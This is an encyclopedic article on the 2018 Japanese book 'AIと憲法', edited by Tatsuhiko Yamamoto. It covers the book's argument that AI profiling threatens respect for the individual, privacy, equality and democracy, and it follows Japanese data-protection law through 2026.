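# AIと憲法 (AI and the Constitution), the 2018 book edited by Tatsuhiko Yamamoto

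## The book, its authors and its idea of a constitution

*AIと憲法*, in English *Artificial Intelligence and the Constitution of Japan*, is a Japanese book about what happens to the country's constitutional principles when companies and the state use artificial intelligence to predict what people are like and what they will do. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional lawyer at Keio University in Tokyo, edited it, and the Nikkei newspaper group's publishing house published it in August 2018. The book is 473 pages long, and fourteen people wrote its preface, prologue, nine chapters, four short columns and closing commentary. Its subjects include privacy, markets, schools, elections and the criminal courts.

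Akemi Yokota (2019) described the book as a specialist work that looks like a general one, in a long review titled *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学* (roughly, "public law for keeping efficiency and economic rationality within bounds"). Yokota, then an associate professor at Chiba University, came to the book from administrative law and had first presented it to a study group on local politics, whose hard-headed members doubted much of it. The review reports their doubts along with Yokota's own. Yokota was not quite an outsider, having contributed, like Yamamoto, to a volume on robots and the law published four months before this book.

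### The authors

Yamamoto, born in 1976, has been a professor at Keio's law school since 2014 and writes on constitutional law and privacy. FIN/SUM (2019), a financial technology conference, listed him as a member of the communications ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto* also lists him as a member of government committees on AI governance and digital platforms. By 2026 he was chairing official groups on the integrity of online information and on international data governance, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Profile*.

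Beside Yamamoto, Fumiko Kudo, Masahiro Kurita and colleagues supplied the rest of the book:

| Part | Subject | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Preface, prologue, chapter 1 | AI and constitutional questions; respect for the individual and privacy | Tatsuhiko Yamamoto |
| Column | The right to data portability (moving one's data from one service to another) | Naoto Ikegai |
| Chapter 2 | The principle of self-determination | Takayuki Furutani |
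| Column | The social climate of AI use, and self-determination | Kodai Zukeyama |
| Chapter 3 | The economic order | Yoshiharu Ichikawa |
| Chapter 4 | Personhood | Masahiro Kurita |
| Column | Dignity | Haruna Kawashima |
| Chapter 5 | The education system | Goro Horiguchi |
| Column | Intellectual property | 太郎田耀 |
| Chapter 6 | Democracy | Eijiro Mizutani |
| Chapter 7 | The electoral system | Fumiko Kudo |
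| Chapter 8 | Trials | Noboru Yanase |
| Chapter 9 | Criminal law | Hiroki Sasakura |
| Commentary | Who "we" are, and AI as an "other" | Satoshi Narihara |

Most of the contributors were between their late twenties and early forties. Some are constitutional or information lawyers, while others work mainly in fields where AI is likely to operate. Ichikawa works on competition law, Sasakura on criminal procedure, and Furutani and Kurita on private law. Yokota thought this mixture was one of the book's attractions. Specialists in such fields tend to overlook how their subject relates to the constitution, but some of them explain the connection in this book.

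### A constitution that obliges the state to act

Yamamoto opens the preface by complaining that the word "constitution" makes people in Japan think of Article 9, which renounces war and forbids the country to maintain armed forces, and of the long dispute over whether to revise the text. Recent events had strengthened this association. In July 2014 Shinzo Abe's cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 to allow collective self-defence, meaning the use of force to aid another country under attack, and parliament passed the matching security laws in September 2015. The foreword *はじめに* (2016) describes how ordinary people rallied around parliament, and how their calls to protect "constitutionalism" spread the word beyond law faculties.

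In March 2018, five months before the book appeared, Abe's Liberal Democratic Party published four proposals for amending the constitution. They would have written the Self-Defence Forces into it, added emergency powers, ended the merging of upper house constituencies and made education free. According to *憲法論3.0* (2022), by the think tank PHP総研, the proposals drew some response but were never put on the political timetable. None of them concerned personal data or the power of companies. Yamamoto calls the debate over-politicised, and someone working on data and privacy might well find it irrelevant.

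The preface also discusses a definition that many Japanese learn, that a constitution is the law that binds state power. Yamamoto accepts this definition but finds it one-sided. It doesn't cover a case where a bank's software refuses someone a loan, because no official has acted. Yamamoto argues that the constitution also obliges the state to "move" actively so that constitutional principles hold in economic markets as well. The state does this mainly by making statutes, which the preface calls laws that realise the constitution or make it concrete. Yokota puts all the working material of administrative law in this category.

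The case law helps explain why the duty has to run through the state. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a graduate whom Mitsubishi Plastics had declined to keep on after a trial period. It held that the constitution's guarantees of equality and freedom of thought do not directly govern dealings between private parties. A person rejected by a company's algorithm therefore cannot rely directly on the constitution against the company, and needs a statute or a court willing to interpret ordinary private law in light of the constitution's values.

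In Chapter 3, Ichikawa observes that the constitution itself does not address the economic order, and that lawyers in various countries therefore give their competition law names such as "economic constitution". This supports the preface by showing a statute that serves a constitutional function in a market. However, if the constitution does not address markets, the legislature's duty to act in them sets a direction but specifies little, and two governments could both claim to fulfil it while passing very different laws.

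The content has to come from principles elsewhere in the text, and two articles matter most for this book. Article 13 guarantees every citizen respect as an individual. It also makes the rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness the highest consideration in lawmaking and government, as long as they do not conflict with the public welfare. Article 14 makes all people equal under the law and bans discrimination in political, economic or social relations based on race, creed, sex, social status or family origin. In *憲法調和的なAI社会は可能か？* (Is a constitution-friendly AI society possible?), a set of slides for the communications ministry, Yamamoto reads Article 14 as a principle against discrimination and applies it to biased algorithms.

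Yamamoto calls the preface's approach to AI "two-eyed", and criticises both enthusiasts who see only its uses and alarmists who see only its threats. He writes that the technology, if people build it into society well, can help to realise constitutional principles better than before. He treats efficiency and economic rationality as legitimate aims, but thinks the law should keep them at a moderate level (*hodohodo*, an everyday word for "in moderation") because their unlimited pursuit could end in a society that tolerates exclusion and the ruin of democracy. The ministry slides present the same programme in practical terms, as weighing the accuracy of a prediction against constitutional values and deciding by law which information a system must not look at. Their last line is "constitutional amendment?" Yamamoto evidently objects to the narrowness of the debate on constitutional revision,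 and does not rule revision out.

At least one summary of the book lost that balance. The technology journalist 横田英史 (2019), in *横田英史の書籍紹介コーナー*, told readers of an engineering trade bulletin that AI prediction rests on a collectivist way of thinking, which treats a person as part of a group, and that the book claims this violates the constitution's basic principle. This is a fair summary of the charge in chapter 1, but it leaves out the other side of the balance, so an engineer who read only the notice could think the book opposes prediction as such.

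Yokota had a deeper worry, that the public might stop supporting constitutional principles. People accept protection for minorities, or procedural rights for the accused, partly because they can imagine ending up in the same position. The book's contributors expect personalised information to isolate people from one another and so weaken that sympathy. If they are right, fewer people will be receptive to the constitutional remedies they propose. Members of the study group already tended to hear constitutional argument as talk of ideals, remote from reality. But their discussions kept returning to how society would receive a machine's output and what people would do with it. Yokota concluded that constitutional argument was still relevant, because these are questions of value and AI raises more of them. This reply shows that somebody will have to argue about values, but leaves open whether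 the answers constitutional lawyers prefer would win.

### Profiling and the data cycle

In the prologue, Yamamoto says the technology is new in its power to predict. His central term is profiling, in which an AI system searches a very large store of past data for correlations and patterns that people would not have guessed. These patterns are then applied to data about a particular person, and the system automatically estimates information about that person that nobody has supplied. Yamamoto lists tastes, health, state of mind, political beliefs, fitness for a job, creditworthiness, academic ability, intelligence and income as things it can estimate.

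Yamamoto expects profiling to become a routine part of a five-step cycle. For example, an online shop might want to know which customers it can safely allow to pay in instalments.

1. **Collection.** The shop pools the purchase and payment records of a million past customers.
2. **Analysis.** Its software finds that customers who order late at night and have recently changed address miss payments in 12 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for customers as a whole.
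3. **Profiling.** A new customer orders at two in the morning from a new address, and the software gives that customer a 12 per cent risk.
4. **Use.** The shop refuses instalments to anyone above 10 per cent, so it refuses this customer.
5. **Tracking.** The shop watches how its later customers pay, checks its predictions against the results and adds the new records to the pool, where the cycle starts again.

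At step 3 the shop has learned nothing about this customer's own reliability. It has placed the customer in what Yamamoto calls a segment, a group of people who share attributes, and used the group's average. In that segment 88 of every hundred people pay on time, and the software cannot tell the new customer apart from the others. Step 5 corrects this only partly, because the shop can follow only the people it gave instalments to and has no record of its mistake when it wrongly refuses someone.

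Yamamoto's example is predictive policing in Chicago, where police used computer forecasts to flag people as likely to become involved in serious crime. A flag gives a probability based on how people with similar attributes tend to behave, yet it can expose someone who has no intention of committing a crime to the power of the police. Acting on the forecasts is rational for police who want to send a limited number of officers where they are most useful. Yamamoto then asks whether this rationality is economic or constitutional, which connects the technical part of the prologue to the preface. An economically rational user can accept a method that is right on average, but Article 13 applies to each person, including those about whom the average is wrong.

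Yamamoto also acknowledges that prediction has benefits. It lets a business or a newspaper tailor what it sends to each recipient, and Yokota admitted to being unwilling, as an ordinary user, to give up such conveniences.

### Imagined cases

Each chapter opens with a "risk scenario", a short invented case that gives author and reader the same picture before the legal argument. Yokota traced the method to *AIがつなげる社会* (The Society that AI Connects; Fukuda, Hayashi and Narihara 2017), a collection on the law and policy of networked AI. Its first editor, Fukuda, had worked in the communications ministry's research institute. Narihara, who co-edited that collection, wrote the closing commentary in *AIと憲法*. Chapter 1 opens with a scenario that Yamamoto had already used in the 2017 collection, about a job applicant whom employers' software keeps rejecting. The ministry slides open with a job applicant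 in the same position.

Law teachers have long used invented cases, and these suit a subject in which people may be harmed without knowing it. A scenario shows which legal questions would arise if certain things happened together, but it is not evidence of how often they do. Some of the book's scenarios are also closer to reality than others. Kudo modelled the one in chapter 7, a contest of political fakes, on the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy was suspected of misusing personal data to steer voters. One of Mizutani's scenarios in chapter 6, in which an automated representative debates human legislators over a bill to ban AI from parliament, was closer to science fiction in 2018.

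### Other Japanese books on AI and law

The book was an early one, but Yokota counted it among a run of Japanese law books on AI between 2016 and 2018. The nearest in time is Yanaga and Shishido (2018), *ロボット・AIと法* (The Laws of Robots and Artificial Intelligence), which appeared in April and to which Yokota and Yamamoto both contributed. Its contents pages list three more of Yamamoto's later contributors, Kudo, Ichikawa and Sasakura. In that volume, thirteen jurists go through the law field by field, from contracts and self-driving cars to robot surgery and autonomous weapons, and ask whether the existing rules still work. Only one of its twelve chapters is on constitutional law, Yamamoto's on whether robots and AI take away human dignity. *AIと憲法* instead uses the constitution as the standard throughout, and discusses contracts or trials as areas where constitutional principles are at risk.

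The constitutional lawyer Sota Kimura, the writer Masaru Sato and the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa published *AI時代の憲法論* (Constitutional Theory in the Age of AI) in November 2018. It grew out of "Will AI choose Trump?", a 2017 symposium held by the Mainichi newspaper's labour union. Kimura spoke there on Trump as a kind of AI, Sato on how AI judges human life, and Yamakawa on whether humanity can control AI. The subtitle is a question about the status of machines, namely whether artificial intelligence has human rights, whereas Yamamoto's preface and prologue are about the people whom machines assess.

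*AI to Shakai to Ho* (AI, Society and Law; Shishido, Ooya and colleagues, 2020) collects two years of round-table talks between lawyers and technical experts, which a law quarterly had printed from spring 2018. Shishido's account of the result is close to Yamamoto's preface: as long as AI remains a tool, society has to maintain values such as freedom and fairness, and the law has a part in that. The talks were meant to explain the technology to lawyers and covered civil, criminal, competition and labour law, whereas Yamamoto's contributors had started from constitutional principle.

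### Private power and digital constitutionalism

The preface's central problem, how constitutional principles can apply to companies, has since become a field of research in Japan. Kinoshita (2021), in *デジタル・メディア・プラットフォームの憲法理論*, argued that concentrated economic power threatens the welfare of citizens as well as consumers, because the large platforms that carry media are gaining political influence on top of their market position. Kinoshita proposed new economic regulation as a remedy. Ichikawa's phrase "economic constitution" suggests a similar approach, in which competition among companies supports democracy as well as keeping prices down.

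The wider field is usually called digital constitutionalism. In *Digital Constitutionalism and Japanese Constitutional Law Studies* (2023), Kento Yamamoto, who teaches at the University of Kitakyushu and is not the book's editor, distinguished two uses of the term. It can mean the view that constitutional values should be the basic principle of digital space, or it can cover all research into ways of realising those values there. A companion paper, *EU の AI 規則案とデジタル立憲主義* (2023), identifies a defining feature of digital constitutionalism as the recognition of private actors as possible holders of power, whom constitutional values should control. The 2018 preface is more conservative, placing the duty on the state and reaching companies only through the laws that the state makes.

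Kento Yamamoto left some hard questions open, including whether constitutional values can really be the basic principle of a space run by private companies, and whether the approach yields any specific measures. Researchers are still pursuing them. Hasegawa, Sako and colleagues (2026) devoted a special feature to this current of thought in the March 2026 issue of *法の理論 44*, an annual of legal philosophy. In November of that year, webあかし's *第12回 ELSIとデジタル立憲主義* (2026), a web series instalment, proposed one specific measure, a legal duty on some technology projects to study their own ethical, legal and social effects. It also discussed voluntary measures by companies, using the example of Anthropic, an AI company that trains its models on a document it calls a constitution. The article warns that the name does not make the document constitutional law. Self-imposed rules of this kind would not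 fulfil the duty described in the preface, because that duty falls on the state.

The idea of an active state is older than these works. In *情報空間への国家介入の見取り図* (2026), Kento Yamamoto quotes the constitutional scholar Nobuyoshi Ashibe, who was writing in 1974 with broadcasting in mind. Ashibe wrote that shielding the mass media from the state was no longer enough, and that citizens' right to adequate information also needed protection. In 2018, Tatsuhiko Yamamoto extended this line of thought from broadcasters to businesses that make predictions.

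The editor's later work has moved toward the power of platforms. Keio University's *山本 龍彦* lists several contributions by Yamamoto to *Monsterizing Platform Power and Law*, a series Keio's research institute published in 2025. The lectures in *サイバーセキュリティと民主主義* (Cybersecurity and Democracy) cast state and platform as Leviathan and Behemoth, the two biblical monsters, under headings such as "power that surpasses the state" and "the state under threat". If that picture is right, the 2018 preface is harder to defend, because a state can enforce constitutional principles in a market only while it is stronger than the companies there.

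## Respect for the individual, privacy and equality

Yamamoto wrote chapter 1, which applies the preface's idea of a constitution to profiling. It opens with the misfortunes of a job applicant. Yamamoto tells the story at length in his ministry slides, where he calls the applicant X.

### The job applicant X and the virtual slum

X, a final-year university student, applies to Y, a telecommunications company whose AI system predicts how suitable each applicant is. Y keeps secret which information the system considers and how it weights each item. After Y rejects the application, X learns that the system also uses material from outside the application form, such as social media. X wonders whether the cause was an online friendship with a civic activist, or a "like" given years ago to a photograph of a foreign dissident. X graduates, takes a job in a fast-food restaurant and applies again the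 next year, but is rejected by Y and by companies B and C, which use the same system. When X asks Y how the system reached its decision, Y refuses to answer, citing trade secrecy.

X drifts between low-paid jobs with employers that don't use such systems, and studies business independently. At thirty, X applies online to bank D for a loan to start a company. The bank uses software to predict how likely applicants are to repay, and it refuses the loan without giving a reason. The years of low-paid work, which X did only because of the earlier rejections, may have counted against X. Over the next few years, every organisation that uses AI predictions excludes X. At the end of the story, a health-monitoring service sends a message to X's phone saying that X seems depressed and should take care, and X loses the will to live after reading it.

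Yamamoto calls this condition the "virtual slum". AI scores repeatedly shut its inhabitants out of jobs and credit, without explanation or a chance to recover. X knows there are many others in the virtual slum but keeps away from them because of a rumour that contact with them on social media lowers a person's score.

The story depends on B and C using the same system as Y. Employers have always misjudged applicants, but they used to make different mistakes, so a person misjudged by one firm could try the next. Takayuki Matsuo, a practising lawyer, used Yamamoto's term in a bar association lecture, *生成AIと法律実務* (Generative AI and Legal Practice, 2024), and also attributed the danger to many firms using the same systems. If a few lending systems come to dominate the market, every bank may refuse people with certain attributes. Matsuo described this as a risk and gave no figures for how many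 people it has affected. On this account, the slum is partly a problem of market concentration, and competition law could help address it even without restrictions on prediction.

### Four layers of respect for the individual

To say what is wrong with X's treatment, Yamamoto divides the principle in Article 13 into four layers, which Yokota sets out in order:

1. **Human dignity.** Every person has worth as a human being.
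2. **Freedom from the group.** Each person counts equally as a personality of their own, and no group may bind them.
3. **Autonomy.** Each person has the capacity to design their own life, and may do so without taking orders from anyone.
4. **Diversity.** People turn out different from one another, and the law respects the differences.

Yamamoto sees autonomy and freedom from the group as the core of the principle. He treats human dignity as the precondition for the rest, and diversity as what results once people are respected. This makes sense because a society could accept that everybody is human and still assign people their places by family or village, so dignity alone would not help X much. Diversity is hard to demand directly because it depends on what people do with their freedom.

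Profiling affects both core layers in X's case. The software places X in a segment, and X cannot plan how to leave it because nobody will tell X what to change.

### Judging a person by a segment

The chapter's central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A prediction describes a segment. Before software can process people with complicated histories, it has to "round" them into abstract attributes, and it then estimates how people with those attributes tend to behave.
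2. A concrete person never reduces to a set of attributes, however many the system holds.
3. Respect for the individual requires others to evaluate a person as an individual.
4. Judging a person by such a prediction may therefore contradict the principle at its root.

Even when a segment is defined by so many attributes that only X fits it, the system still uses other people's records to predict what X will do next. This answers an objection to premise 2 that someone who builds these systems might raise, which is that the system seems to assess the individual once a segment shrinks to one person.

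Premise 3 is more open to objection. Human recruiters also sort people by university and grades, and the law sets a minimum age for driving without testing each teenager's maturity. If respect for the individual ruled out every judgment by category, it would rule out these too. The conflict must therefore be a matter of degree, as Yamamoto seems to accept. The word "may" in the conclusion is his, and the prologue raises the question of how to balance efficiency against respect for the individual. The answer presumably depends on how much the person stands to lose and whether they have a chance to reply.

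Predictive policing in Chicago, the book's example of a forecast already in use, does badly on both counts. The police are part of the state, so this case doesn't depend on whether constitutional principles apply to private companies. A person the police flag may have a great deal to lose and has little to argue against, because the flag is based on what other people did. The flag also treats the person's choice as partly made before they have made it. The slides call this a "prison called probability", a phrase from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who writes about big data. A shop that uses the same kind of forecast to pick an advertisement does much less harm, and the argument gives little reason to forbid it.

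Better accuracy would help people whom the system misjudges, but it would not answer Yamamoto's basic objection, because none of its premises depends on the prediction being wrong. A system that was right about 95 people in a hundred would still judge each of them as a member of a segment.

### More data and its costs

The obvious response is still to improve accuracy. Yamamoto says accuracy grows in proportion to the amount of data, so "more data" becomes a basic principle of a society that relies on AI. If the bank's system had had data on X's years of private study, it might have approved the loan. According to Yokota, the chapter then explains the drawbacks of collecting more data.

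More data usually means older data, so a person's past stays with them. Yamamoto counts the freedom to start one's life over as part of respect for the individual. He proposes to recast the "right to be forgotten", a right to have information about oneself erased, as a right to remove "data stigma" under certain conditions. The slides cite the Supreme Court's judgment of 8 February 1994 on the nonfiction book *Gyakuten* (Reversal) as a precedent. The book had printed the real name of a man who had served a prison sentence and then built a new life elsewhere. The court upheld an award of damages and recognised that a person has an interest in rehabilitation without obstruction. The precedent supports Yamamoto's proposal only in part, because *Gyakuten* exposed the man to the reading public, whereas a scoring system can lower someone's score for an old conviction without disclosing it to anybody.

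A second problem is that inborn traits return as grounds for judgment. Genetic information could sharpen many predictions, but the constitution has rejected discrimination on grounds that people cannot change. The slides cite a Supreme Court ruling of 4 September 2013, which struck down a rule that gave a child of unmarried parents half the inheritance of a child of married ones. The court reasoned that the law must not disadvantage children for something they could not choose or correct. Applied to profiling, this reasoning would exclude much more than genes, including a parent's income. In 2026, members of parliament raised the issue of profiling children by parental income and school results.

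The third problem concerns privacy. Japanese lawyers have come to understand privacy as a right to control one's information, but when people use that right to withhold data, the system has less to learn from. Yamamoto calls this the privacy dilemma. Withholding data may also harm others like them, because a system treats anyone missing from its data as if they did not exist. He takes an example from a US Federal Trade Commission report, in which a survey used smartphone location data to find roads in need of repair. Residents of high-income areas supplied a disproportionate share of the data, so the survey could miss potholes in poorer areas. Yokota compares the problem to vaccination, where individual refusals can undermine a benefit for everybody.

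Yamamoto sees a partial solution in letting people contribute data to a common pool without being identifiable. A system that collects data to find general patterns does not need to identify any particular person, so the pool could supply its data without directly infringing the right to control one's information. But each attribute added to the pool makes it easier to work out who somebody is.

Data can also reflect past discrimination. In Matsuo's example, a bank trains its software on its staff's past loan decisions. If the staff were prejudiced, the software learns the prejudice. Adding another ten years of the same bank's decisions would only confirm the pattern, whereas the road survey would improve with data from poorer residents' phones. Matsuo also cites the Netherlands, where an algorithm meant to detect improper benefit claims led to unjustified demands that people in poor areas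 repay childcare allowances.

Article 14 covers such cases when the prejudice concerns race or sex. It is less clear how the article applies to people who share only a statistical profile, such as customers who shop late at night and have just moved house. The slides list the "inferior" segment under the heading "new discrimination?"

### Statistical and constitutional fairness

Yamamoto describes the dispute over inborn traits as a clash between two ideas of fairness. In data science and insurance mathematics, a decision is fair when it matches the measured risk. In constitutional law, it also matters whether the decision rests on something the person should have to answer for.

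Suppose that one customer in ten carries a gene linked to a disease, and that carriers cost a health insurer 150,000 yen a year while everyone else costs 100,000. Under statistical fairness, each group pays what it costs. On the constitutional view, everyone should pay the same 105,000 yen, because nobody chose the gene. Both calculations are correct, and more data cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about which differences between people should affect what they pay.

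Yokota found this clash troubling and doubted that many citizens would accept its constitutional side. In the insurance example, nine people in ten pay 5,000 yen more than their own risk justifies. They might agree to this if they could imagine being the tenth, but Yokota feared that personalised information was weakening this kind of sympathy. Prediction may weaken it further, because a common price protects everyone against bad luck while nobody knows who the carriers are, but after the genetic test nine people know they are paying for somebody else.

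### Inference as acquisition

Yamamoto's most specific legal proposal concerns sensitive personal information. Japanese data protection law in principle requires businesses to get consent before acquiring it (Article 17(2) when the book appeared, now Article 20(2)). Businesses can get around this rule by inferring the information through profiling, which Yamamoto calls roundabout acquisition. For example, a shop can predict from purchases whether a customer is ill, without asking the customer or buying a medical record.

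Yamamoto finds a basis for closing the gap in a lawsuit over Yukio Mishima's novel *After the Banquet*. A well-known politician had sued because readers could recognise him in the hero. On 28 September 1964 the Tokyo District Court held that privacy protects information that people might take for facts of someone's private life, so a passage could violate privacy even if Mishima had made it up. Yamamoto applies this test to computers. He argues that if a computer outputs a highly accurate prediction about sensitive matters, and people would ordinarily be likely to take it for fact, the law should treat the business as having acquired sensitive information. The business would then need consent beforehand.

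The conditions in Yamamoto's test partly answer the objection that people have always guessed such things. A pharmacist may suspect that a regular customer is ill, and no law has ever required consent for the suspicion. But that suspicion stays in the pharmacist's head, while colleagues can read, store and act on output on a screen. They are also likely to believe it, because people tend to trust automated judgments too much, which the book calls automation bias.

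The proposal still has difficulties. People may not take "72 per cent likely to be depressed" for a fact. The requirement of high accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the 1964 judgment, which protected people against convincing fiction. Someone whom a poor system wrongly labels as ill may suffer as much as someone whom a good system labels correctly. Consent would do little to protect X, who wanted the job badly enough to agree to almost anything.

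### Information banks and data portability

Chapter 1 also describes arrangements that could help people control their data. An information bank holds a person's data and decides, based on the person's preferences, which businesses may see it. Data portability is the right to move one's data from one business to another. Interest in it grew after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which includes such a right, took effect in 2018. Yamamoto also discusses whether competition law should treat a dominant platform's collection of personal data as an abuse of its position.

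These tools would make the right to control one's information easier to exercise in practice, since few people can track where their data go. But they only work on data that a person has handed over. X could move every record to a new provider and still receive the same score from Y, B and C, because the patterns behind the score come from other people's data.

### Japanese data protection law since 2018

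Parliament has made two relevant amendments to the data protection law. One, in 2020, added what is now Article 19, which forbids businesses to use personal information in ways that may encourage or induce unlawful or unjust acts. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, began a further review in November 2023, according to its January 2026 policy document.

Yamamoto was one of eight experts who submitted views during that review. The summary of opinions (2025) does not match names to opinions, but several resemble the book's argument. One called for the law to treat inferring sensitive information as acquiring it. Another complained that the commission had contradicted itself by proposing to involve people in decisions about their data where the effects on them were direct, while postponing the question of profiling, where the effects are often very direct.

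The review ended in an amendment that parliament passed on 10 July 2026. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe explains it in the newsletter *個人情報保護法ニュース No.22* (2026). The amendment's best-known part is an exception for making statistics, which includes some AI development. It will let businesses collect sensitive information that is already public, and share personal data with one another, without the consent of the people concerned. Businesses must publish what they are doing and may not use the data for anything else. Opposition members of the upper house moved to exclude sensitive information from the exception but lost the vote.

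The exception resembles Yamamoto's common pool. Watanabe's rule of thumb for its limits is whether the output is applied to an individual. Training a general model on large amounts of data can qualify. Scoring individual job applicants in principle does not, and a business may not make hiring decisions with data it collected under the exception. A system outside the exception can still be legal, and Y could go on scoring applicants under the ordinary rules.

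The amendment contains neither a general rule on profiling nor the proposed rule that would treat inference as acquisition. When members of parliament asked about the use of AI analysis in hiring, lending and insurance, the government pointed to Article 19 and to the laws against discrimination in each field. These would do little for X unless X first learned why Y refused.

Enforcement has improved somewhat. The law introduces administrative fines, but only for certain violations that affect more than 1,000 people, and it bases them on what the business gained. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative law, welcomed the stronger enforcement powers in an interview with BUSINESS LAWYERS, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026). The commission has only about 240 staff and cannot catch every violation, so he regretted that the government had dropped a plan to let consumer groups sue.

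Committees in both houses attached a resolution asking the government to keep studying how to regulate profiling. They noted reports that businesses commonly infer people's beliefs from the advertisements they view and what they buy. Watanabe expects profiling to be a main issue at the next review. Most of the amendment takes effect by July 2028, and the law calls for a review every three years after that. Unless parliament acts sooner, Japan may not have a rule on profiling until about 2031.

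## Democracy and elections

Platforms choose which news and campaign messages a person sees by the same kind of profiling that kept X out of work. Chapters 6 and 7 cover the effects on politics. Eijiro Mizutani, who wrote chapter 6, came to the subject from research on the press. His doctoral thesis was about renewing press freedom after the digital revolution (Keio University examiners, 2019).

### Replacing politicians or assisting them

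In Mizutani's first scenario, an automated representative gathers the people's opinions and speaks for them in parliament. It might be more efficient than a politician and would never betray the voters. Mizutani points to a real project to create a "robot president".

Replacing elected representatives would require a constitutional amendment, since Article 43 requires both houses to consist of elected members. Mizutani adds that, for the people to remain sovereign, they must still be able to amend the constitution again and bring representatives back under the new arrangement. Otherwise one generation could vote away the power of later generations to govern themselves.

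A milder option keeps the politicians and gives them a system that identifies what the public wants but has not said. In April 2018, a candidate for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promised to use AI to identify local problems from the city assembly's minutes, but lost. Even this use raises a question of equality, because people who leave little data have less influence on the result. Yamamoto calls this a "disparity in the value of votes" in his ministry slides, using the phrase Japanese lawyers apply to constituencies of unequal size.

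### What a correlation cannot justify

AI can also propose policies. Mizutani's main example is a programme by the public broadcaster NHK, whose title means roughly "We asked AI: what are you going to do, Japan?" Its system searched public data for figures that rise and fall together. Yokota discusses two of the results:

- Where more people in their forties live alone, there are more suicides, deaths from starvation, empty houses and ambulance calls. The birth rate and the membership of old people's clubs are lower.
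- Where there are more love hotels, which rent rooms to couples by the hour, women receive larger bonuses.

The first result attracted attention, and Tokyo's Arakawa ward began to consider whether it needed to respond. The second does not seem to have led anyone to propose building love hotels, even though the system had produced both results in the same way and given no reason for either.

Choosing a policy requires knowing what would happen if one of the figures changed, and a correlation does not show this. Big cities may simply have more love hotels and also more employers who pay large bonuses, in which case building another hotel would not raise anyone's pay. The result about people in their forties sounds more sensible but has the same problem. Living alone may damage people's health, which would favour home visits, or low pay may both damage their health and keep them single, which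 would favour higher wages. Somebody has to work out which explanation is right before the ward spends money.

For Mizutani, democratic legitimacy comes from what the chapter calls institutionalised deliberation, in which informal debate among citizens supplies the topics and formal proceedings in parliament lead to decisions. Politicians, officials and voters ask one another for reasons, and some change their minds after seeing the matter from another side. Critics of advisory referendums had already worried about a popular will expressed only as numbers. Mizutani expects the careless use of AI to have a similar effect, because people cannot question or persuade a number.

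Accountability also suffers. When a policy fails, voters can expect the politician to explain the mistake and try something else, and "the data were incomplete" is a poor explanation. Mizutani quotes a short story by the novelist Satoshi Hase in which a politician who has handed decisions over to AI admits to having merely bet on the machine's dice, much as earlier politicians trusted fortune-tellers.

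Yokota's study group doubted that the NHK system had found anything about people in their forties that humans could not have seen. Some thought a politician who named single people as a social problem would cause offence, while using a machine to raise the subject would let everyone avoid the blame. Yokota found this use of AI extremely dangerous, because people who trust automated output too readily might later accept a result that nobody can explain. Politicians could also withhold output they dislike. In Hase's story, the government's system recommends that the prime minister resign, and a character says that a tool whose results cannot be suppressed is useless in politics.

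### A code of ethics and rival AIs

Mizutani proposes a code of ethics for the political use of AI. It would set aside time for people to deliberate on whether a correlation reflects a cause, create a body to monitor transparency, and bar politicians from using AI in certain areas. Yokota wondered how anyone would make the code effective. The doubt seems justified, since the politicians bound by the code would have a motive to hide results.

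In a footnote to the chapter, Mizutani offers an idea that relies less on good behaviour. In Japan the cabinet drafts most important bills, and the ruling party reviews them before they reach parliamentary committees. If the cabinet supported its bills with an AI analysis, each party could use its own AI system to criticise them and draft alternatives. Mizutani calls this a separation of powers between AIs. It would give the opposition a motive to expose a weak correlation. But if the parties' systems learned from the same public statistics, they might all find the same pattern, and people would still have to debate its cause.

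### From the "Daily Me" to the "Daily You"

Mizutani's second scenario is about personalisation, the selection of news, advertising or messages for each user based on their predicted interests. Critics of the early internet feared the "Daily Me", a newspaper that readers put together to suit themselves. Mizutani thinks the newer "Daily You", in which AI makes the selection for the reader, is worse.

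Suppose two neighbours will vote in the same city election. Thirty years ago, one read a conservative newspaper and the other a liberal one. Each had knowingly chosen a slanted paper, and knew that many thousands of other people were reading the same front page. Each also came across stories there that didn't interest them. Today the first neighbour's feed is full of crime reports, and the second's is mostly about football.

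The neighbours didn't ask for this selection and can't see what the software left out, so each may take the feed for an unbiased picture of the world. Readers can at least recognise and criticise an editor's slant as somebody's intention, but they receive the "Daily You" passively.

The neighbours no longer have the same facts to argue about, so they cannot test each other's beliefs. People who hear mainly from those who agree with them tend to move towards more extreme views, which researchers call group polarisation. The idea of a "we" that decides things together weakens, and passive readers become easier to mobilise. Parliament still passes laws, but fewer citizens have helped form the opinions behind them. Mizutani expected software that writes news automatically to speed up these changes.

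The steps are plausible, but each needs its own evidence. The argument also depends on how much of their news people get from a single feed, since a voter who also watches the evening news still sees some of the same news as other voters.

### Cambridge Analytica and the marketplace of ideas

Chapter 7, by Fumiko Kudo, describes a contest of political fakes and is closer to real events. Through a personality quiz, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on the people who took it and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. It then worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Nobody has shown that its messages decided the election, but the methods Kudo describes are not limited to that firm.

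Microtargeting campaigns divide voters into small groups and send each a different message, such as one about schools to parents and one about crime to their neighbours. A campaign can infer voters' political views without asking for them. Opponents and journalists could answer and check posters that everyone saw, but nobody can easily rebut a promise that only its intended audience has seen. In his slides, Yamamoto describes such elections as marketing, with the politician as the product, and warns that they separate winning office from governing. A candidate who has promised different things to different groups has no clear mandate for any programme.

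Kudo then discusses false news. Much of the invented news that favoured Trump came from Macedonia, and part of the trade was closer to entertainment than to propaganda. This is a problem for the marketplace of ideas, the theory that free competition among opinions drives out false and poor ones. Shohei Eto, a constitutional lawyer at Hitotsubashi University, told a study group on media law that the theory rests on three conditions, which he took from his colleague Masahiro Sogabe: more information is better, the state interferes as little as possible, and people can judge the information they receive for themselves. An amusing story can succeed whether or not it is true, because its readers lose nothing by believing it. Kudo also predicted that AI would mass-produce false stories faster than fact-checkers could handle them, four years before ChatGPT made such writing almost free.

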